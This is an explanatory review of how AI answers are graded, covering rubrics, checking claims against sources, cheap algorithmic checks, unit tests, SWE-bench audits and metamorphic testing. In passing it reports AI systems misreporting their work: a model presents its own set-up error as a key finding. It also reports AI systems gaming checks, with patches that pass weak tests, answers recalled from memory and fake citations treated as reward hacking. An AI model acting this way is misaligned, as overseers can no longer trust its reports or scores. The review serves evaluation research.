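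The experiment probably overstates how well comparing answers works. The researchers created the quality levels by prompting a model, which made answers better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers often do well on one issue and badly on another, and a rubric can record that. Comparison also only ranks answers, and the top-ranked one may still not be good enough to use.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The researchers still count this as failure, because they would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. They would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%.

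The rubric items a model misses may be the ones that matter most. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report like this could satisfy rubric items about running the experiment and presenting results, even though its main conclusion came from a set-up mistake.

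Epoch AI published another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. People did the grading. A model judge might have been too generous to its own work, as Krumdick and colleagues' judges were to their own wrong answers.

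## Checking claims against sources

Somebody has to write an answer key or a rubric for each question, but a document that shows whether an answer is correct often already exists, such as a contract, a news article or an encyclopedia entry. A grader can split the answer into claims and check each one against the document. This takes careful reading, but usually less knowledge of the subject than writing the answer would.

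Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931. It reopened in 2022 after a fire, and it has a café." A grader with the museum's web page splits the answer into four claims, looks for the passage relevant to each, and decides whether that passage supports the claim.

| Claim | Passage on the museum's page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour Museum opened in 1931 | "Open to the public since 1931" | Supported |
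| The Harbour Museum reopened in 2022 | "We reopened in 2022 after the flood" | Supported |
| The museum had closed because of a fire | "We reopened in 2022 after the flood" | Contradicted |
| The museum has a café | None | No evidence |

The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score, which depends on the rule used. Two of the four claims have support, so the score could be 50%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) excludes from the count any claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, which would make the score two out of three. Under that rule, adding details that nobody can check doesn't lower a generator's score. A stricter rule fails the whole answer if any claim lacks support.

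Splitting helps because the chatbot's second sentence mixes true and false claims, and a grader that judged it whole would have to accept or reject all of it. But a split-off claim like "It reopened in 2022" is useless on its own, because a grader can't tell what reopened. And if the splitter drops the claim about the fire, no later step can catch the error. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that extracted claims should follow from the original text, cover everything in it that can be checked, and keep their meaning when read alone.

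### From Wikipedia to web search

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a widely used measure. It splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. A model's score is the average share across the questions it doesn't refuse to answer. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

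The researchers had people use Wikipedia to check biographies written by three AI systems. The checking cost about $4 per biography. They then had ChatGPT check the facts, first with no source and then with relevant passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of facts that each check accepted.

| System that wrote the biographies | People | ChatGPT, no source | ChatGPT, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
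| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Without the passages, ChatGPT gave its own biographies the highest score and PerplexityAI's the lowest, although people had found PerplexityAI's the most accurate. With the passages, it ranked the three systems in the same order as people had and came within seven points of each human score.

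A judge's average score can be accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. A smaller model, combined with a second method, scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT within two points of the human scores, closer than ChatGPT came when it was the judge. Yet ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts. The smaller model wrongly accepted about as many facts as it wrongly rejected, so its errors roughly cancelled out in the average, while most of ChatGPT's errors were unsupported facts that it accepted.

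Wikipedia suits biographies but doesn't cover everything people ask about, so SAFE, a checker from 2024, searches Google for each fact. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's test set also accounts for how much information people want in an answer, which FActScore ignores. Without this, a model could score 100% by making only one safe statement.

Searching separately for every fact is slow and expensive, so later systems reduce the work. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, which extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass through a small model, and FaStFact, which skips the search for claims it can already judge with confidence. Skipping a search is risky because the verdict then depends on what the model already knows, as in blind grading. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses evidence it has already found. It also reports the share of unsupported claims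 it wrongly accepts, which is one minus the true negative rate.

### How accurate the checkers are

Developers still need such checks because models often add claims that the source doesn't support, even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes faithfulness to a supplied document among its four measures of factual accuracy.

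LLM-AggreFact, a common test for the checkers, is a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson ran their checker, GauntletScore, on all 29,320 test claims, and its balanced accuracy averaged 79.51% across the datasets. The best published system scored 79.45%, but the difference is far smaller than the margin of error. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can recalculate the score.

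GauntletScore splits claims into parts and has models from different companies check each part. It counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. It accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and rejected 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone on whole claims, accepted 89.1% and rejected 66.6%.

The gain was largest for news summaries that were mostly right but contained one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the single model caught 21, often because GauntletScore read the summary one sentence at a time. It did worse than the single model on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted 71% of the supported claims instead of 88%. Many of the supported claims it rejected were fair paraphrases or had one trivial detail missing from the source.

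These rates limit what a grader can conclude about one long answer. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, all supported, and the checker accepts each with a probability of 81.9%, independently of the others. All 20 would pass only about 2% of the time, so requiring every claim to pass would reject nearly every fully supported answer. Counting accepted claims wouldn't reliably distinguish such an answer from one with a single unsupported claim. Their average counts would be 16.4 and 15.8, and chance typically moves the count by nearly two. Averaging over hundreds of answers would make the difference visible.

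Some of the errors may be in the benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and wrongly labelled examples in datasets of this kind, so even a perfect checker might not score 100%.

### What the source adds

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured how much having the source helps a judge by keeping the judge, its instructions and the scoring fixed and changing only what the judge was given. Its seven benchmarks included summaries, translations and answers based on retrieved documents.

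In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to give a cost. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Three judges checked 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies were between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The best judge without the source scored far below the worst judge with it, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. A more capable model can reason better about the text it has, but it has no access to the contents of a document it wasn't given.

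Giving the judge the source article mostly helped by reducing false alarms. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it caught slightly fewer errors.

The researchers then gave the judge a reference summary, which a person had written from the same article.

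| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences it flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving judges an accurate summary along with the article undid most of the article's benefit. A likely reason is that two good summaries can select different facts. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed a museum and the repairs cost £2 million, but the reference summary leaves out the cost. A sentence about the cost is faithful to the article but has no match in the reference, so a judge that compares the two summaries will flag it. The researchers suggest that judges compare summaries because it is easier than searching a long article for evidence, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

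On questions with a single correct answer, where a mismatch with the key means the answer is wrong, the key worked even better than the source. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the key and 0.852 with the source alone. Adding the key to the source raised the score by about 0.05.

In one test on answers to questions, the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. False alarms fell to 2.88 when the judge received the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for every error it reported.

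A source's relevance matters more than its length. Replacing the right source with one from another question produced 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source. Even the right source doesn't always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. When systems revised their answers using feedback from a judge without the relevant material, the answers could get worse.

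The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and based their predictions on a theory of control systems from the 1950s. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance, and most of the quantitative ones derived from the theory failed. The broad contrast between judges with and without the source held up. The LLM-AggreFact figures are the most convincing because they depend only on human labels. In some other tests, a small model decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. On one benchmark, giving judges the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under a generous matching rule, but made no clear difference under a strict one.

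### Grading legal answers with the statutes at hand

People can also use sources to grade answers in fields they don't know. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the study's authors did this with GPT-4o's answers to questions that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. They used the official answers and the statutes, and their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, and both graders would have followed any mistake in the official answer. The study also didn't test the graders without the official answer or without the statutes, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

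Somebody also had to find the right statutes. One question was whether an outside corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is legally "windowless". The fire-safety decree contains the rule about windowless storeys, but a decree on buildings defines floor area, so a grader with only the first document can't settle the question. Even after training on questions from this field, the best automatic search method returned only 67% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results.

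A grader should at least notice when its sources are incomplete. Researchers tested a similar ability in models that were answering questions. They withheld one of the two documents each question needed and offered "cannot be determined" as an option. GPT-4o chose that option 72% of the time, compared with 43% for HyperClovaX-14B, a Korean model. Further training on legal texts made two other models better at answering when they had both documents, but worse at recognising when one was missing.

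### Gaps in the record

If a source doesn't mention a claim, the claim may be false or the source may be incomplete. Min and colleagues found both cases when they examined 30 claims that people had marked as unsupported in PerplexityAI's biographies. One biography gave the actress Julia Faye a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions this. At least one of them probably would if it were true, so the omission is good evidence that the claim is false. Another biography placed the writer Zamfir Arbore on the staff of a newspaper. Arbore's page didn't mention this but the newspaper's page did, so the human checkers had made a mistake.

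Checks for invented citations have the same problem. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers added a model with web search to review the citations the first check had not confirmed.

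A source can also be out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel studied this with internet standards in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). Newer standards often replace older ones, and the publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old standard for a date when it was no longer in force. Judges saw the title, date and abstract of each standard, minus any sentence in the abstract that stated the replacement.

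When the judges also had a correct record of whether the cited standard was in force, they caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. A simple program could have done this by looking up each standard in the record. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts, no record | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
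|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it could still see both texts. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. Replacing "in force" with the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't bring any judge back to its original level.

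The warning helped three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Some test answers cited older standards that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such answers with no record, none with the incomplete record, and 8 again with the warning added. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record rather than weigh it against the texts. When judges could report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the others rarely or never did.

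These results allow a rough estimate of how complete a record must be. Gemini caught 43 of the 48 errors from the texts alone. With a record, it caught every error that the record covered but only 1 in 24 of the others. If the record lacked more than about 11% of the replacements, Gemini would therefore catch fewer errors with it than without it. For Claude, which caught only 37 errors from the texts, the threshold is about 37%. Even above these thresholds, both judges would raise fewer false alarms with the record.

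The numbers are small, although a second random choice of deleted replacements, half of them new, gave a similar result. Internet standards may also be an easy case. A new standard often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces, and the judges seemed to treat this resemblance as evidence of replacement. Contracts may be harder, because an amendment may look nothing like the original.

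### Sources that don't support the claim, or are wrong

A real, current citation can still fail to support a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example from a court filing that cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct reference, but quoted words that do not appear in the judgment. A check that the case exists would pass this citation, and so might a reader who knows that line of cases, because the quoted principle sounds like something from it.

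A citation alone is weak evidence that a source supports a claim. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Careful writers also cite sources that don't fully support their claims. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a check of 15 claims in a first draft against their sources. One source contradicted its claim, and four claims were broader than the evidence.

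To catch these errors, a judge has to compare the exact claim with the exact passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) instructs its judge to use only a quotation from a medical guideline, and no outside knowledge, when deciding whether the quotation supports a statement. Otherwise the judge might accept a statement because it is true, even if the quotation doesn't support it. The judge can give partial credit, but must answer "contradicted" if the quotation contradicts any part of the statement.

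Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate. It describes how Mary lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) checks for misleading omissions by giving a model all the facts from a news article and the subset that an AI discussion kept. The model judges whether the subset would mislead a reader. Losing a caveat or counterevidence could make the subset misleading even if many other facts remained. A model doing this check needs to see the whole article, or a list of everything in it, because the 11% of the text closest to the claims may not include what the answer left out. It also has to decide which missing facts matter. If a rubric's writer foresaw an omission, one criterion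 can cover it.

The source may also be wrong. In one of the 30 cases that Min and colleagues examined, Wikipedia contradicted itself about a film producer. A table listed one award for the film *Kick*, while the text mentioned several and cited a news article that didn't support this. PerplexityAI had repeated the mistake. FActScore assumes that the source is consistent, and it measures whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so an error in the source does the same harm as an error in an answer key.

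### Questions that are easy to confirm

Each question in BrowseComp, the set of web-search questions built backwards from known facts, lists several conditions that a grader can check against sources. A simple invented example is "Which football club, founded in the 1890s, once played at a ground named after a dentist and lost a cup final to a club from its own city?" If a generator names a club, a grader can check the three conditions with three searches. Without a name, someone might have to look through thousands of clubs, because there is probably no website that lists them by all three conditions.

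Wei writes that solving a real BrowseComp problem often means browsing hundreds of websites. The question writers also confirmed that the problems were hard for AI systems of the time. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), ChatGPT could not solve them with or without web browsing, and neither could an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system built for long searches.

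The conditions in these questions already form a list of claims to check, so the grader doesn't have to split up a long answer or decide what it should have included. The benchmark's judge doesn't need to check the conditions because it can compare the answer with the fact the question writer started from, so checking them is more useful when there is no answer key.

A second answer may still fit all the conditions, though, and the grader depends on what the search can find. A page that gives 1904 as the club's founding year would rule the answer out. But if no page mentions a dentist, the ground's name may have another origin, or its history may not be online.

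## Tests and other cheap checks that a program can run

A program can check many answers with a short calculation that takes a fraction of a second and doesn't need a language model. Other answers, such as the claim that a football club once played at a ground named after a dentist, require a web search to check.

Suppose a question asks for a root of x³ − 4x² + x + 6, meaning a value of x that makes the expression zero, and a generator answers 3. Substituting 3 gives 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0, so the answer is right. This is a settling check, because every correct answer passes it and every wrong one fails. If the question asks for all the roots, substitution is only a partial check, because it can't show whether the generator missed any. But if the generator also gives the factors (x + 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), the grader can multiply them out to confirm that they equal the original expression. The product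 is zero only when one of the factors is zero, so the only roots are −1, 2 and 3.

Sometimes a little extra information lets a program prove an answer correct when it could otherwise check only part of it. If a generator says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, a grader can confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but this doesn't show that 6 is the greatest common divisor, because 3 divides both too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a checker that also requires an equation such as 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 must divide the right-hand side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6.

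A partial check is easy to mistake for a conclusive one. The same work examined a checker in LEDA, a library of algorithms, for programs that pair up the points of a network along its links. The checker never confirmed that the proposed pairs were linked in the network.

### Right units, wrong answer

Physics has many partial checks. Suppose a generator gives *v*²/*g* as the maximum height of a ball thrown straight up at speed *v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The correct height is *v*²/(2*g*), so the answer is twice as large as it should be.

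| Check | Result for *v*²/*g* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Units | (m/s)² divided by m/s² gives metres | Pass |
| Sign | The height is positive | Pass |
| Limiting case: no initial speed | The height is zero | Pass |
| Limiting case: very strong gravity | The height is close to zero | Pass |
| Total energy | A 1 kg ball thrown at 20 m/s has 200 joules but would need 400 to rise that far | Fail |

(The last row takes *g* as 10 m/s².)

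The first four checks would pass any positive multiple of the right answer. The energy check catches the error because it depends on the actual number. It also comes close to solving the problem, since anyone who sets the two energies equal can work out the height.

### How partial checks combine

Suppose a grader has three checks that each catch half of all wrong answers. If the checks are independent, they let through 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one wrong answer in eight. If they all catch the same errors, they let through one in two, and the second and third checks add nothing. If two of them catch different halves of the errors, those two together let no wrong answers through.

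If half of a generator's answers are correct and every correct answer passes, then 89% of the accepted answers are correct when the three checks are independent, and 67% when they catch the same errors. The grader can't tell from the number of checks which figure applies. For example, the units, sign and limiting-case checks above all miss a wrong numerical factor, even though there are four of them.

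Adding a partial check that every correct answer passes can't lower the true positive rate. But many practical checks reject some correct answers, and these rejections add up, as they do when any one of several judges can veto an answer.

### Freivalds' algorithm

A grader can make checks independent by choosing them at random, as Freivalds' algorithm does for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square grids of numbers) by the usual method takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers, while multiplying a matrix by a vector (a single column of numbers) takes only *n*². To test whether a matrix *C* is the product *AB*, the grader draws a random vector *r* whose entries are each 0 or 1. It calculates *Br*, multiplies *A* by the result, and accepts *C* if the final product equals *Cr*. The test takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² (Rao, 2023, *Lecture 13*).

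Take these matrices, where *C* should have 8 in the bottom right corner instead of 9:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

There are four possible vectors, and two of them catch the error.

| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
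| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Reject |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it ignores the second column of *C*.

A wrong *C* passes at most half the time. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in some row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the *i*th. If every entry of *r* except the *j*th stays fixed, changing the *j*th from 0 to 1 changes the *i*th entry of *Dr* by *d*, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero.

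A correct *C* always passes, so the grader can repeat the test without rejecting a right answer. The probability that a wrong *C* passes *k* rounds with fresh random vectors is at most $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the usual way to compute the product. The grader needs fewer rounds if the random values come from a wider range. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington's *CSE525*, the bound for each round falls from 1/2 to 1/*d* in a number system with *d* elements if the entries of *r* can take any of the *d* values.

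This guarantee holds for every wrong *C*, whatever the kind or size of the error, as long as the generator can't predict *r*. If the grader always used (1, 0), a generator could put anything in the second column of *C* without being caught.

### Checking a result instead of a program

Freivalds' algorithm is an example of a program checker, an idea due to the computer scientist Manuel Blum and the subject of Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A checker runs after a program and judges its output on one particular input. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives two conditions for it:

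- If the program is correct on every input, the checker always accepts.
- If the program's output on this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with very high probability.

If a program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict, because it can run the program on other inputs and might find a fault there. These extra runs can make checking slower than the original calculation, according to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014).

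Program checking is useful because the fastest methods are often complicated and easy to program wrongly. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) points out that a checker lets programmers rely on an algorithm they don't fully understand. A grader can rely on an AI system's answer in the same way. However, a checker can't detect errors that were already in the data. If someone miscopies a matrix and gives the copy to both the program and the checker, the checker will accept a product correctly computed from the wrong matrix.

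To check a sorted list, a program must confirm both that it is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) suggests a quick check that the output is in order and has the same length as the input, but this would accept 1, 2, 2 as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* adds a random test that the two lists contain the same numbers. It turns the input into the expression (x − 3)(x − 1)(x − 2) and the output into (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 2), then compares their values at a random x. At x = 5 the values are 24 and 36, so the lists differ. For lists of 1,000 numbers, two different expressions of this kind can agree at no more than 999 values of x, so an x chosen at random from a billion values would almost certainly expose the error.

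### What passing a unit test means

A unit test is a partial check that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Choosing inputs at random doesn't give unit tests the guarantee that Freivalds' algorithm has, because if a bug affects only one input in a billion, thousands of random tests will probably miss it.

Coverage is the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. If no test runs a line, passing the tests is no evidence that the line works. But a test can also run a faulty line without exposing the fault. In an example from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. Its code sorted the elements, but its last line converted them to a set, which doesn't keep the order. Every test ran that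 line, but the elements happened to come out in order on the original test inputs. The bug showed only when the researchers used the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small bug, such as "<" changed to "≤", and counts how many copies fail at least one test.

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to strengthen the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. They gave ChatGPT each reference solution and had it generate difficult inputs. A program then made many variations of these inputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. When 26 models were retested, the largest drop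 in pass rate ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each task. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the new ones.

Most of the new tests were redundant. The researchers kept about 16 per task, chosen to cover different branches, catch different artificial bugs or expose different wrong programs, and these were nearly as effective as the full set. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, which act as the answer key here. EvalPlus is still used, for example in *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which models revise code over several turns.

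### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench tests AI agents on real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report or request and the project's code, then writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests used to grade it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the patch has to pass tests that fail without a fix, to check that it solves the issue, and tests that passed before, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for faulty tests and unclear descriptions.

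Most of the tests come from the change that originally fixed the issue. The developers wrote them to confirm that their own fix worked, so they didn't need to anticipate every other fix, correct or incorrect.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the original fix behaved differently, and found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. Some differences are harmless, so they studied 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Together, these weaknesses had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

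One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a certain setting was off, the library also rejected ordinary points. The patch fixed this by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, which made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates too.

A larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more errors. It retested 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, and its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

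Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests for each task, then add tests to run any relevant lines the first ones had missed. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and the researchers used those that still went undetected to create further tests. The tests for missed lines raised the number of tasks on which at least one previously passing patch failed only from 190 to 198, while the tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251.

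The new tests also had errors. In 53 of the 500 tasks, they required details specific to the original fix, and the researchers had to correct them. Excluding those 53 tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total.

It can be hard to say whether a stronger test is fair. One task was to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The original fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped this conversion but passed the original test, because its password was already text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords in any other form, so the new test arguably requires something nobody asked for.

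### Right fixes that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour outside the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

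An agent can pass a badly specified test by remembering the original fix from its training data, so a pass may be evidence of memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its reasoning on one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and linked it to a later version of the software.

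OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark had tests that checked too little, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found.

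The most recent figures, from November 2026, are in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026). Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and decided whether a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models thought it could. This method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. On tasks with known labels, it caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Those tasks were clear cases, though, and none of the sound ones came from SWE-bench Pro.

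One flagged task is to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the code returns exactly "0-0-0", a value the task description doesn't mention. A fix that returns whatever the user typed would stop the crash but fail the test.

On average, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. To find out whether strict tests were responsible, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks. They then reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed despite passing all the tests for existing behaviour, and 61% passed with the loosened tests.

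Loosening any test will let more patches through, including wrong ones. When the researchers had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of failed patches that were correct. If that whole 61% were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain 7 to 12 percentage points.

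The two kinds of error push scores in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out for each agent. Stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 agents in Yu and colleagues' audit, and looser tests changed the rank of 28 in Aggarwal and Hu's.

### Tests that share the generator's mistakes

Coding agents often write tests for their own patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits, that such a test may depend on the same misreading of the issue as the patch. If an agent writes a function that rounds down because it misread an instruction to round up, its test will also expect rounding down, and the incorrect patch will pass.

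Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers record who wrote each test, what the expected result is based on, whether the agent saw the test or its outcome while working, and whether the test ran properly. In one early experiment on repairing the PHP programming language, the patched version of PHP helped run the tests that judged it.

### Checking an answer by changing the question

A unit test needs an expected output, which may not exist for a new problem. Metamorphic testing instead changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, adding a road to a map can't make the shortest route between two towns longer. If a route-finding program returns a longer route after someone adds a road, at least one of its two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the shortest route.

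In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) applied this idea to a language model's written reasoning. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten makes no sense.

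Hegde's software turned these steps into a small program that takes the numbers in the question as inputs. It then changed the price from $2 to $5. The program gave 5 × 41 = 205, but when the model answered the altered question, it said 450. The two don't match, so the original reasoning fails the check. (The right answer to the altered question is 45, but the check doesn't need it.)

The experiment used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The software could test 847 of the model's 1,319 answers. Of those 847, 31.6% were correct, compared with 60.6% of the ones that passed the check. The check rejected 83.6% of the wrong answers but also 45.5% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69. The model often solved the original question and then got the altered one wrong, since it answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly.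 Because correct answers can fail in this way, it isn't a partial check in the strict sense.

Hegde also tried a simpler check that looked for signs of error within the reasoning, such as false equations or unexplained numbers. Two thirds of the wrong answers contained no false equation. The check flagged only 12% of the answers that followed a wrong plan without arithmetic mistakes, compared with 18% of the correct answers. The altered-question check rejected 78% of the answers with wrong plans.

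The two checks were good at finding different errors, but combining them helped only modestly. The chance that a wrong answer looked more suspicious than a correct one rose from 0.740 with the simpler check to 0.773 with both. This gain is tentative because Hegde had looked at the test results while exploring how to weight the checks.

The altered-question check misses mistakes that the model repeats. If the model had multiplied the same two numbers in the second question, its answer would have matched the program's and the wrong reasoning would have passed. A stronger model would probably fail fewer checks through carelessness, but if its remaining mistakes were more consistent, the check would miss more of them.

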